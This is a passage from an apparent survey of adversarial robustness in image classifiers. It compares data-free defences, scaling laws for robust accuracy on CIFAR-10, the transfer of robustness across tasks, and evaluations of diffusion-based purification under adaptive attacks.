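The table compares FERD and DFHL on CIFAR-10. DFHL was the strongest earlier method in most of the tests. Yuan and colleagues designed it in 2024 to copy a robust model using only the model's predicted labels, so it represents the case where the defender has the model's outputs but not its weights. "Worst" means the class with the lowest accuracy.

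| Student and method | Clean, average | Clean, worst | AutoAttack, average | AutoAttack, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, DFHL | 74.4% | 58.6% | 36.4% | 18.5% |
| ResNet-18, FERD | 79.9% | 68.2% | 39.3% | 19.6% |
| MobileNet-V2, DFHL | 70.8% | 50.6% | 32.6% | 13.7% |
| MobileNet-V2, FERD | 78.0% | 66.8% | 38.0% | 20.1% |

FERD clearly helps the worst class of the MobileNet student. For the ResNet-18 student, the gain is 1.1 points, which is about the sampling error for a class with 1,000 test images. Even with FERD, an attacker defeats each student on about four fifths of the images in its worst class. On CIFAR-100, the ResNet-18 student averaged 22.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, but only 4.4% on the least robust tenth of the classes.

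The measured robustness of FERD's ResNet-18 student depends heavily on the attack. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 55.1% under PGD, nearly 16 points higher than under AutoAttack. For DFARD's ResNet-18 student, the difference was under 4 points. Li and colleagues do not state the perturbation budget in their main text, so FERD's higher figures are not proof that it is better than DFARD.

### The anti-adversary layer

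Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*, proposed a defence that needs no images, no generator and no training. It needs only the weights of the classifier, because it computes gradients each time an image arrives:

1. Classify the image and note the predicted class.
2. Change the pixels by PGD-like steps that lower the loss for that class, making the classifier more confident in its own prediction.
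3. Classify the changed image and return the result.

The defender usually takes two steps of 0.15 per pixel value, so it can move a value by up to 0.30, almost ten times as far as an attacker with a budget of 8/255. Clean accuracy barely changes because the layer reinforces whatever the classifier already predicted.

The layer worked very well against black-box attacks that estimate gradients from the classifier's output. With 10,000 queries per image, the NES attack reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 ResNet-18's accuracy from 93.7% to 4.8%. With the layer (and a smaller step of 0.01), accuracy under the same attack was 72.7%. An ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50 improved from 21.0% to 66.0%.

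Alfarra and colleagues ran AutoAttack only on classifiers that were already robust. At 8/255, the layer seemed to raise the accuracy of five such CIFAR-10 networks under attack by about 19 points each. The best network went from 60.5% to 79.2%, which would exceed every RobustBench result for this threat model mentioned so far.

Their analysis of adaptive attacks undermines these figures. An attacker can ignore the layer and look for a perturbation that fools the original classifier. The layer then receives the wrong prediction and makes the classifier more confident in it. Any perturbation that fools the classifier therefore also fools the full defence, so the layer adds no robustness in the worst case. The network's true robust accuracy with the layer is at most about 60.5%, and an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with 0% robust accuracy still has practically none after the layer is added. The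 19 points come from AutoAttack missing perturbations that exist, because the extra steps hide the useful gradients. RobustBench excludes defences of this kind.

Alfarra and colleagues reply that a fully informed attacker is the least realistic kind, since many commercial services hide their models' weights. The layer may be worthwhile for such a service, though it requires a few extra passes through the network. But it changes the confidence scores and almost never the label, so an attacker who uses only the labels, or who builds the perturbation on a similar network, faces nearly the same classifier as before.

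### Comparing the methods

All figures in this table are for CIFAR-10 and ℓ∞ perturbations. The diffusion denoisers from the previous section are missing because their main results are for other datasets and ℓ2 perturbations.

| Method | What it needs | Source of robustness | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Threat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, wide network | Real images and labels | Created | 76.8% | 44.0% | White-box, 8/255 |
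| DataFreeShield, wide network | Weights of an ordinary classifier | Created | 76.6% | 14.8% | White-box, 8/255 |
| DFARD, ResNet-18 | Weights of a robust teacher | Transferred | 66.4% | 32.1% | White-box, 8/255 |
| DFHL, ResNet-18 | Labels from a robust teacher | Transferred | 74.4% | 36.4% | White-box, budget not stated |
| FERD, ResNet-18 | Weights of a robust teacher | Transferred | 79.9% | 39.3% | White-box, budget not stated |
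| Anti-adversary layer on a robust classifier | Weights of that classifier | Already present | 88.3% | 79.2% under AutoAttack, at most about 60.5% under adaptive attack | White-box, 8/255 |

Of the data-free methods in the table, only DataFreeShield starts with a fragile classifier, so only its result, 14.8%, measures newly created robustness.

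## How far more data and computation have closed the gap

If networks lack robustness because they have too little data or computation, adding more of either should keep raising robust accuracy, whereas a limit set by geometry or fragile features should stop the gains well short of 100%. CIFAR-10 has the longest record of attempts to close the gap this way. Between 2020 and 2024, researchers went from 50,000 training images to 500 million, and robust accuracy at the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 rose from about 57% to 73.71%.

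### From borrowed photographs to generated ones

In 2019, Carmon and colleagues added unlabelled photographs to the training data. An ordinary network can label such photographs fairly accurately, and the penalty in TRADES needs no label. But photographs similar to the training images are not always available, so in 2021 several groups trained diffusion models on CIFAR-10's own training images and used them to generate more.

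*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) lists the main accuracy results under AutoAttack. Gowal and colleagues reached 57.14% in 2020 with a network of 267 million parameters and no extra images. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (Sehwag and colleagues, 2021) reached 60.60% with 10 million generated images. The 2020 network design reached 66.11% with 100 million generated images and longer training, close to the 66.58% of the best network on the leaderboard that used outside photographs.

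Wang's group kept the training method almost unchanged but switched to a newer diffusion model, which lowered the FID (Fréchet inception distance) of the generated images from about 3.3 to 1.8. FID measures image quality by comparing the statistics of generated and real images, using features from a pretrained network, and lower is better. With 50 million of the new images, the 267-million-parameter network reached 70.69% robust accuracy, beating the networks that used outside photographs.

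These records changed several things at once. Wang and colleagues also ran experiments that come close to changing one thing at a time, mostly on a network about a seventh of that size:

| What changed | From | To | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of generated images | none | 1 million | 54.4% → 63.4% |
| Number of generated images | 1 million | 50 million | 63.4% → 64.5% |
| Training length, with 20 million generated images | 400 passes | 2,400 passes | 63.7% → 67.3% |
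| Training length, with no generated images | 400 passes | 800 passes | 54.6% → 53.1% |
| Network size, with 1 million generated images | smaller network | 267 million parameters | 63.4% → 65.5% |

Much of the apparent plateau in the second row comes from the fixed length of training. Every pass in these experiments uses 50,000 images, of which about 35,000 are generated. In 400 passes the network sees about 14 million generated images, so it never sees most of a set of 50 million. Accuracy starts rising again when the network trains for longer, but longer training doesn't help without generated images.

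### Why images made from the same photographs can help

A diffusion model trained on 50,000 photographs learns what cats and trucks look like only from those photographs, so it is a little surprising that its output improves robustness at all.

Generated images help partly by preventing memorisation, because a network that is continually trained on new images has to learn patterns that apply to more than one of them. When Wang and colleagues used only the real images, the network ended training with robust accuracy nearly 60 points higher on training images than on test images. Its test accuracy had also fallen 9.1 points from its peak, which is the robust overfitting that Rice and colleagues described. The fall was 5.4 points with 100,000 generated images and 0.8 points with 200,000, and it disappeared with 500,000.

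The diffusion model also seems to learn things from the photographs that a classifier doesn't learn through adversarial training. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) tested this by using the diffusion model's internal features instead of its generated images. During adversarial training, they trained the classifier to make its features for an attacked image resemble the diffusion model's features for the original image with a little noise added. Without generated images, this raised robust accuracy from 55.27% to 57.71% and clean accuracy from 84.62% to 89.18%.

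Learning to reconstruct images apparently matters, because practice with noisy images does not explain the benefit of using diffusion features as a target. Huang and colleagues trained a network of the same design as the diffusion model's encoder to classify noisy images, then used its features as the target instead. In a setting with 1 million generated images, robust accuracy was 62.62% with these features, 64.09% with the diffusion features and 63.35% with no target. However, the diffusion features are not very robust by themselves, since a simple classifier trained on them resists only small perturbations.

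Generated images can improve robustness even when their quality is poor. Wang's group generated 1 million images with only five denoising steps, which gave a very poor FID of 35.5. Training on them still produced 57.8% robust accuracy, compared with 54.4% without generated images. Robust accuracy was 62.8% with ten steps and 63.4% with twenty. Huang and colleagues suggest that quality may not be the main reason generated images help, and they cite evidence that such images are easier to classify than real ones.

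Generated images improve robustness more when the model producing them has been trained on additional real photographs. Adversarial training on TinyImageNet, a set of small pictures taken from ImageNet, gives 21.56% robust accuracy. Wang's group added 1 million images from a diffusion model trained only on TinyImageNet and reached 23.40%. With images from a model trained on all of ImageNet, they reached 31.30%. The two experiments also used different mixes of real and generated images, but that is unlikely to account for a gap of eight points. The more likely explanation is that the ImageNet model was trained on many more real photographs, including photographs of the same classes.

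### A scaling law for robustness

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts how well a network will do from its size and the amount of data. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, fitted one for CIFAR-10. They adversarially trained eight networks, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million generated images, and showed the network nearly every image only once. They repeated this with seven sources of images, whose FID ranged from 35.5 down to 1.65. Their main formula is

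L = A/N^α + B′/D^β + E′,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. L is the TRADES loss on test images, which counts both clean and attacked performance. The first term is the loss from having too small a network and the second the loss from having too few images. E′ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and infinitely many images. The fitted values are A = 6.69, α = 0.24 and β = 0.23, and the other two quantities depend on image quality:

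E′ = 0.48·(1 + FID)^0.16 and B′ = 9.89·(1 + FID)^(−0.28).

The small exponents make progress slow. Doubling the number of parameters shrinks the first term by only 15%, and doubling the number of images shrinks the second by about the same percentage. Halving both terms takes about 18 times as many parameters and 20 times as many images. Computation grows with the product of the two, so it rises more than 350-fold.

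To turn a loss into an accuracy, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a straight line to their results:

accuracy ≈ 1.2575 − 0.7496·L.

If the generated images were statistically identical to real ones (FID = 0), E′ would be 0.48 and accuracy could never exceed about 90%. At an FID of 1.65, the best they had, the same formulas give a ceiling of about 84%. Reaching 90% would therefore require a better generator as well as more computation.

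The law implied that Wang's record network was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. Bartoldson's group used the same amount of computation to train a network of 79 million parameters, instead of 267 million, on more images, and it reached 71.59% robust accuracy instead of 70.69%. Another network, trained only on generated images, reached 71.7%. Their best network had 366 million parameters and was trained on 500 million images, 300 million of them distinct. It reached 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy, and training it took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

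"Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies" estimates that humans classify about 90% of attacked images correctly, and that a network would need roughly 10³⁰ operations to match them, even with an unlimited supply of perfect training images. That is several hundred million times what the paper's best network used, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors then available.

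The formula predicted the losses of networks trained on two sources of images that were not used to fit it, and training with the settings derived from it beat the previous record. The projected ceiling is much less certain. A second formula from the same group gives a remaining loss of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which lowers the ceiling to about 87%. None of the networks had a robust accuracy much above 75%, so nobody knows whether the linear relationship between loss and accuracy continues to 90%. The law also describes only one training method and one family of networks, and a better method would have different constants.

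### Attacked images that no longer show their label

A ceiling below 100% could mean that the training method is flawed, or that the attack makes some test images impossible to classify. To find out, Bartoldson's group looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. Three members of the group and GPT-4, a language model that can also read images, named the class of each image. The three people then classified the unaltered versions.

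On 2,629 of the attacked images, people were right about 64% of the time, and their accuracy was about 25% lower than on the unaltered versions. Assuming people would classify the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, and GPT-4's would be 85.31%.

The group counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four participants named its class correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, about 7% of the test set. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people made the same mistake. One picture of a horse, for example, looked like a dog after the attack. The rest were mostly too unclear to identify. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy is 79.49% and human accuracy is 96.46%.

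A budget of 8/255 is apparently large enough to change the true label of some 32 × 32 pictures, which is a problem for the benchmark. It also qualifies Yang's finding that CIFAR-10 images of different classes are far apart, because an attacker can make a horse look like a dog without turning the picture into another image in the dataset.

The study is weaker as a measurement of human robustness. Three colleagues are a small sample, and they knew the purpose of the research. They also made mistakes on the unaltered versions, probably on 300 to 400 of the 2,629, so perhaps 3 or 4 of the missing 9.5 points were not caused by the attack. Removing images that people failed to recognise is bound to raise the human score. The attacks targeted the network, so the result is weak evidence of how people would do against perturbations designed to fool people.

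Bartoldson and colleagues point out that the human figure of 90.46% is close to the ceiling from their scaling law. I would not read much into the match, because the ceiling is for a network under attack, while the human figure comes from people looking at images made to fool a network. Both numbers could also easily be off by several points. The invalid images make a ceiling somewhere below 100% plausible, but they cannot explain why networks are still at 74%.

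### Later results, ImageNet and other kinds of attack

Huang and colleagues combined their method with 50 million generated images and raised a network's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 71.31% to 72.03%. Bartoldson reached 73.71% with ten times as many training images. Huang's method is a partial substitute for scale. With 1 million generated images, it gave 64.09% after 400 passes, while ordinary adversarial training needed 800 passes to reach 63.96%. For the same type of network, the method added 2.4 points without generated images and 0.6 points with 20 million, as one would expect if the method and the generated images draw on the same knowledge.

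They also tested both ideas on ImageNet, at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 71.91% | 49.40% |
| With 4 million generated images | 74.40% | 54.34% |
| With generated images and diffusion features | 76.30% | 56.42% |

A second network design improved from 51.62% to 55.53%. So extra images also help on large photographs, and clean accuracy rises along with robust accuracy. But these networks were first trained on a large outside collection of unlabelled images, so the figures don't show how much a network can learn from ImageNet's photographs alone. There is also no scaling law for ImageNet comparable to the one for CIFAR-10.

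More data helps most against the attack used in training. Huang and colleagues report that Wang's 267-million-parameter network, trained against ℓ∞ attacks with 50 million generated images, has 69.78% robust accuracy against ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 0.5. A network of the same design, trained against ℓ2 attacks with the same number of images, reaches 84.86%.

Certified accuracy follows a similar pattern. Prach and Lampert got about 62% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.14 with the real CIFAR-10 images, and they report that the best 1-Lipschitz network reaches 78.1% with 1 million generated images. Its developers chose those images using a model trained on 940 million other images, so this network also benefited from data from outside CIFAR-10.

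### What the curve implies for each explanation

More images helped, as the data view predicted. But Schmidt's lower bound, like any theorem about sample complexity, counts real, independent examples, and Wang's network reached 70.69% with the same 50,000 real images that had given earlier networks 54% to 57%. The earlier networks therefore fell short because they failed to extract the information in those images, not because they had too few. That information must be finite, and the TinyImageNet experiment suggests that on harder tasks it runs out early.

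The results also support the view that size and computation matter, since the fitted exponents for parameters and images are almost equal. They don't show why size matters, because the scaling law would look the same whether a small network is unable to represent a more robust classifier or gradient descent has more trouble finding one.

Networks do not seem to lose a fixed amount of clean accuracy by giving up fragile features. Clean accuracy rose from about 85% to 93.68% as robust accuracy rose, when it should have fallen if accurate classification depended on those features. The remaining gap of about one percentage point from an ordinary network may be such a loss, or it may disappear with more scale.

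The curve provides the least evidence about geometry. A ceiling near 90% would fit the claim that every classifier must have errors close to some images, but invalid images and imperfect generators would also produce a ceiling. The slow power law is no better evidence, because ordinary image classifiers and language models also improve slowly as they grow, even without attacks.

The curve also doesn't test the idea that ordinary gradient descent tends to find fragile solutions, because every network on it had adversarial training. The nearest evidence comes from networks trained without it. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 workshop paper, compares 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, and finds that robustness grows with the logarithm of both data and model size. Its tests used random noise, masks, image corruptions and changes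 of style, but did not search for the worst-case change within a budget. CLIP's huge training set gave it almost no protection against worst-case attacks.

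## Whether data-free methods remove the need for data

Choi and colleagues described their text-to-image method as achieving robustness "without using any data". That could mean three different things:

- The person who makes the classifier robust has none of the task's images.
- None of the networks involved ever learned from the task's images.
- None of them learned from a large set of images of any kind.

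A method that needs none of the task's images is very useful to someone who has downloaded another person's classifier. But the data view is about how much information a robust classifier requires, so such a method is strong evidence against it only if the pretrained components also lack that information.

### Where the data went

The text-to-image method still depends on data through its pretrained components. According to its developers, the generator, DeepFloyd-IF, was trained on about 1.2 billion captioned images, more than 900 times the 1.28 million in ImageNet's usual training set. CLIP was trained on another 400 million. The other data-free methods recover information about the task's images from a classifier already trained on them.

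| Method | Task images behind its components | Other images behind its components |
|---|---|---|
| Text-to-image denoiser with an ImageNet ResNet-50 | 1.28 million | about 1.2 billion |
| Text-to-image denoiser with CLIP | none on purpose | about 1.6 billion |
| DataFreeShield on CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | none |
| DFARD on CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | none |

All four spare the user from collecting the task's images, but none avoids both task images and a large dataset.

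The combination with CLIP comes closest to using no task data, but it relies on a billion pictures from the web, which must include many pets, cars and meals, the subjects of several test sets. The method did much worse on subjects that are probably rarer online. At an ℓ2 budget of 1.0, certified accuracy was 46.5% on pets, 5.0% on satellite photographs and 0.8% on diseased crops. CLIP's own weakness on crops and satellite photographs explains only part of the difference, since certified accuracy is 54% of CLIP's clean accuracy for pets, 12% for satellite photographs and 4% for crops.

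DataFreeShield relies on far less data in total, but at 8/255 it reached only a third of the robust accuracy achieved with the real images. Either an ordinary classifier's weights retain too little about its training images, or the method recovers too little of what they retain. DFARD does better, but only because someone had already trained its teacher adversarially on the 50,000 images.

### The argument that robustness can be reused

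Choi and colleagues compare their method to CLIP. CLIP needed an enormous dataset, but it was still a discovery that one network could then recognise pets, cars and food without separate training for each. Similarly, one generator, trained to produce pictures and not to resist attacks, made CLIP more robust on all twelve image collections they tested.

A comparison on ImageNet supports this argument. With CLIP as the classifier and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the text-to-image denoiser gave 29.6% certified accuracy before any adaptation, and a diffusion model trained on ImageNet gave 30.2%. At a budget of 1.0, the figures were 17.6% and 19.8%. A good denoiser therefore doesn't need images from the task, and data from elsewhere can serve many tasks. But the result doesn't show that robustness needs less data, because the text-to-image denoiser had learned from more than 900 times as many images as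 the ImageNet model.

### Robustness on classes that nobody attacked

If robustness is reusable, it should also spread within a network, from the images perturbed in adversarial training to the unperturbed ones. Losch, Omran and colleagues (2024) tested this on CIFAR-10 in *On Adversarial Training without Perturbing All Examples*. They trained a ResNet-18 on all ten classes but used PGD to perturb the images of only one class. They then attacked every class with AutoAttack at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The table shows four of their ten runs.

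| Only class perturbed in training | Robust accuracy on that class | Same class after full adversarial training | Average robust accuracy on the other nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 50% | 41% | 37.8% |
| Bird | 80% | 53% | 34.3% |
| Truck | 92% | 81% | 21.9% |
| Car | 94% | 85% | 17.1% |

Ordinary training gives almost 0% robust accuracy on every class, and full adversarial training gives about 72% on the nine classes other than cats. Perturbing only cats gave those nine classes about half the robustness they get from full adversarial training. Perturbing classes that are hard to recognise helped the others most. Resemblance between classes mattered less than one might expect, since perturbing birds gave trucks 56% robust accuracy and perturbing cars gave them only 35%.

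The perturbed class always ended up more robust than it does after full adversarial training, possibly in part because the network learned a shortcut. If every perturbed training image shows a bird, the network can learn to predict "bird" whenever an image looks perturbed. This would lower its robust accuracy on the other nine classes, so these figures may understate how much robustness classes can share.

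Losch and colleagues also perturbed only a fixed subset of the training images, drawn from all the classes. Perturbing half of the training images (25,000 for CIFAR-10 and 112,000 for a 200-class subset of ImageNet) gave nearly the same robust accuracy as perturbing all of them. Choosing the images at random worked about as well as choosing the hardest.

However, these experiments reduce only the number of attacks, and the networks still trained on clean, labelled photographs of every class. Training on perturbed cats can evidently help a network with trucks that it already recognises, but the results don't show that it could become robust on a class with few training photographs.

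### Robustness carried over to new tasks

A stricter test is whether robustness transfers to a new task. Losch and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-100 or the ImageNet subset, froze them, and trained a small new classifier on their features for a different task. Perturbing only 30% of the original training images gave nearly as much robustness on the new task as perturbing all of them. This required giving the perturbed images extra weight in the loss. When they perturbed only 10 of CIFAR-100's classes, giving the perturbed and clean images equal total weight raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 8% to 30%.

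Nern, Raj and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, proved a condition under which such a transfer works. Let g(x) be the frozen network's features for an image x, and let the new classifier give class c the score f_c(x) = W_c·g(x). A perturbation δ changes the lead of the top class y over another class j by at most

‖W_y − W_j‖₂ · ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖₂.

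The answer therefore cannot change if, for every permitted δ,

‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖₂ < min_(j≠y) (f_y(x) − f_j(x)) / ‖W_y − W_j‖₂.

For instance, if the top class leads by 3 and the two weight vectors are 1.5 apart, the features can move by almost 2 without changing the predicted class. The left side of the condition doesn't depend on labels, so a user can estimate it on unlabelled images before training the new classifier.

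Nern and colleagues tried this with two networks from RobustBench that others had trained adversarially against ℓ∞ attacks. The last column gives the average distance an attack could move the features, on a scale that differs between the two networks.

| Original training set | New task | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Feature movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 70.9% | 42.2% | 0.98 |
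| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image (landscapes and streets) | 78.5% | 56.8% | 1.05 |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 84% | 56.2% | 2.11 |
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 91.2% | 85.3% | 2.75 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 92% | 16% | 15.7 |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 87% | 0% | 53.2 |

An attack moved the ImageNet network's features by only 1.27 on ImageNet's own pictures. The network stayed robust on photographs of scenes but not on tiny pictures enlarged to ImageNet's size, though it still classified those accurately without an attack. Nern and colleagues attribute the loss to the difference between ImageNet's images and the new ones. Their explanation fits the text-to-image method's poor results on crops and satellite photographs, and the failure of adversarial training on borrowed medical images.

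Retraining all the weights on the new task, instead of only the last layer, raised the ImageNet network's robust accuracy on Fashion-MNIST from 0% to 63.5% but lowered the CIFAR-100 network's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 42.2% to 3.9%. Robustness can therefore carry over to a new task, but further training can also destroy it.

### Converting ℓ2 certificates to ℓ∞ budgets

The text-to-image results cover ℓ2 budgets up to 1.0, but most records on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are for ℓ∞ attacks. With d pixel values, an ℓ∞ attacker with budget ε can make changes of ℓ2 length up to ε√d. So a certificate with ℓ2 radius R covers all of these changes only if ε is at most R/√d.

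| Certified ℓ2 radius | Guaranteed ℓ∞ budget, CIFAR-10 (3,072 values) | Guaranteed ℓ∞ budget, ImageNet (150,528 values) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 0.3/255 |
| 0.64 | 2.9/255 | 0.4/255 |
| 1.0 | 4.6/255 | 0.7/255 |
| 3.0 | 13.8/255 | 2.0/255 |

Researchers usually test adversarially trained ImageNet networks at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, about six times what an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 guarantees. Converting from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 is even less favourable, because an ℓ2 attacker can concentrate the whole change in one pixel value. A proof for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 therefore guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 0.031.

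The ResNet-50 comparison, in which the text-to-image pipeline and adversarial training nearly tie, is therefore fair for small ℓ2 changes, but it gives little evidence of which method would do better against ℓ∞ attacks.

### Diffusion purification under stronger attacks

The closest evidence about ℓ∞ attacks comes from DiffPure, a defence introduced in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022). DiffPure adds noise to an image, removes it in many steps with a diffusion model, and classifies the result without a vote. DiffPure isn't data-free, since its diffusion model for CIFAR-10 was trained on CIFAR-10, but it relies on the same kind of denoiser. In the original tests, it reached about 71% robust accuracy at 8/255, as high as the best adversarially trained networks of 2023.

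Those tests overestimated DiffPure's robustness. Computing a gradient through dozens of denoising steps takes too much memory, so the original evaluation approximated it with a numerical technique called the adjoint method. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, built the attack on a shorter process that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps, so they could compute its gradients directly. They ran 200 steps of PGD and averaged each gradient over 20 random runs of the defence. DiffPure's robust accuracy fell from 74.4% with the adjoint method to 46.8%. GDMP, another diffusion defence, fell from 75.6% to 24.1%. *ADBM* (2024) reports 45.8% for DiffPure under a further adaptive attack.

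AutoAttack turned out to be the weaker test for these defences, leaving DiffPure at 63.6%, so newer results measured with it call for caution. *NADD* (Nguyen and Ta, 2026) reports a record 44.23% on ImageNet at 4/255 for a purification method that uses more noise, but this was measured with AutoAttack. Even if that figure is accurate, it is 12 points below the result for the adversarially trained network that Huang's group improved with generated images and diffusion features.

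DiffPure held up much better against small ℓ2 changes, with 79.5% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.5 under Lee and Kim's attack. It can fail completely against attacks that aren't limited by an ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm. DiffBreak, a 2025 attack by Kassis and colleagues, instead limits how different the image looks, and it makes smooth, large-scale changes that diffusion models have trouble removing. In tests reported in *TARO* (2026), DiffBreak reduced the robust accuracy of both a version of DiffPure and single-step denoising to 0.0% on CIFAR-10.

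None of this invalidates the certificates of smoothed classifiers. Their proof covers every perturbation within the certified radius, and DiffBreak's changes can exceed that radius. But the guarantee applies only to the vote over many runs, so a user who runs the pipeline once per image to save time loses it.

### Why diffusion models help

*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) finds that purification with a diffusion model moves attacked images further from the originals, contrary to the usual explanation that it moves them back. On CIFAR-10, the average ℓ2 distance from the originals rose from 1.08 before purification to 3.64 after it. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) also finds that purification rarely restores the original response and more often smooths perturbations into a consistent direction.

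Liu and Wei attribute the protection to randomness and compression. To separate the two effects, they gave the attacker the random numbers that the defence would use in the test.

| Robust accuracy | Random numbers unknown | Unknown, gradients averaged over many runs | Known |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 71.9% | 59.3% | 23.7% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 63.7% | 59.0% | 29.5% |

They count only the last column as genuine robustness and attribute the rest to gradient masking. I think that is too strict. An attacker normally can't know random numbers that the defender has yet to draw, and perturbations made for one draw often fail on another (robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was then 77.4%). Randomized smoothing also depends on random noise, and its guarantee is proven. Their objection to the standard test is still good, because averaged gradients target the defence's average behaviour while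 the test uses a single random run. Smoothing largely avoids this mismatch because its vote is itself an average over many runs.

Compression is what remains when the random numbers stay fixed. Liu and Wei measure it by adding a small random perturbation η to an image x and comparing the outputs of the purifier f:

compression rate = ‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖ / ‖η‖.

With 50 noise steps, the compression rate was 0.30, so differences between nearby images shrank to 30% of their original size, and robust accuracy against the fully informed attacker was 8.6%. The rate fell to 0.23 with 100 steps and 0.20 with 150, while robust accuracy rose to 23.7% and then 35.3%. A prediction based on the compression rate and the distance from each purified image to the classifier's nearest error gave 26.0% for the 100-step case, close to the measured 23.7%.

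The analysis suggests that the compression acts mainly in directions in which natural images hardly vary, and leaves changes along the data manifold largely intact. A diffusion model could learn many of these directions from unlabelled pictures of almost anything, which may be why a general-purpose generator can do nearly as well as one trained on the task.

### Effects on the rival explanations

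The data-free results are the clearest evidence against the idea that every task needs its own large training set for robustness. Robustness may still need a lot of data from somewhere, because the strongest methods depend on more than a billion images.

Adding only a denoiser made an unmodified ResNet-50 fairly robust, which also weakens any version of the feature view in which ordinary training teaches a network only fragile patterns. The same network is fragile without the denoiser, so the results are compatible with the view that gradient descent selects fragile solutions.

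These results give some support to the view that robustness needs larger networks or more computation. The text-to-image pipeline adds a large second network and runs it many times per image, whereas DataFreeShield keeps the original network's size and achieves much less robustness. The evidence on geometry is mixed. If purification shrinks mainly off-manifold changes, it addresses the directions that account for most of an ordinary network's extra fragility but does little about errors on the manifold.

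An experiment could separate the effect of the amount of data from the effect of its source. Researchers would train diffusion models of the same size on, for example, 50,000, 1 million, 50 million and 1 billion images, with and without images of the task's classes. They would put each model in front of the same frozen classifier, then compare certified accuracy at the same ℓ2 radii and robust accuracy under an adaptive ℓ∞ attack. Carlini's CIFAR-10 pipeline, whose two networks were trained on the same 50,000 images, is one data point for this comparison.

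If certified accuracy levelled off after a million images of unrelated subjects, the data view would be much weaker. If it kept rising up to a billion, data-free methods would only have moved the need for data from the classifier to the generator. Repeating the experiment with larger and smaller diffusion models would show how much of the benefit comes from model size.
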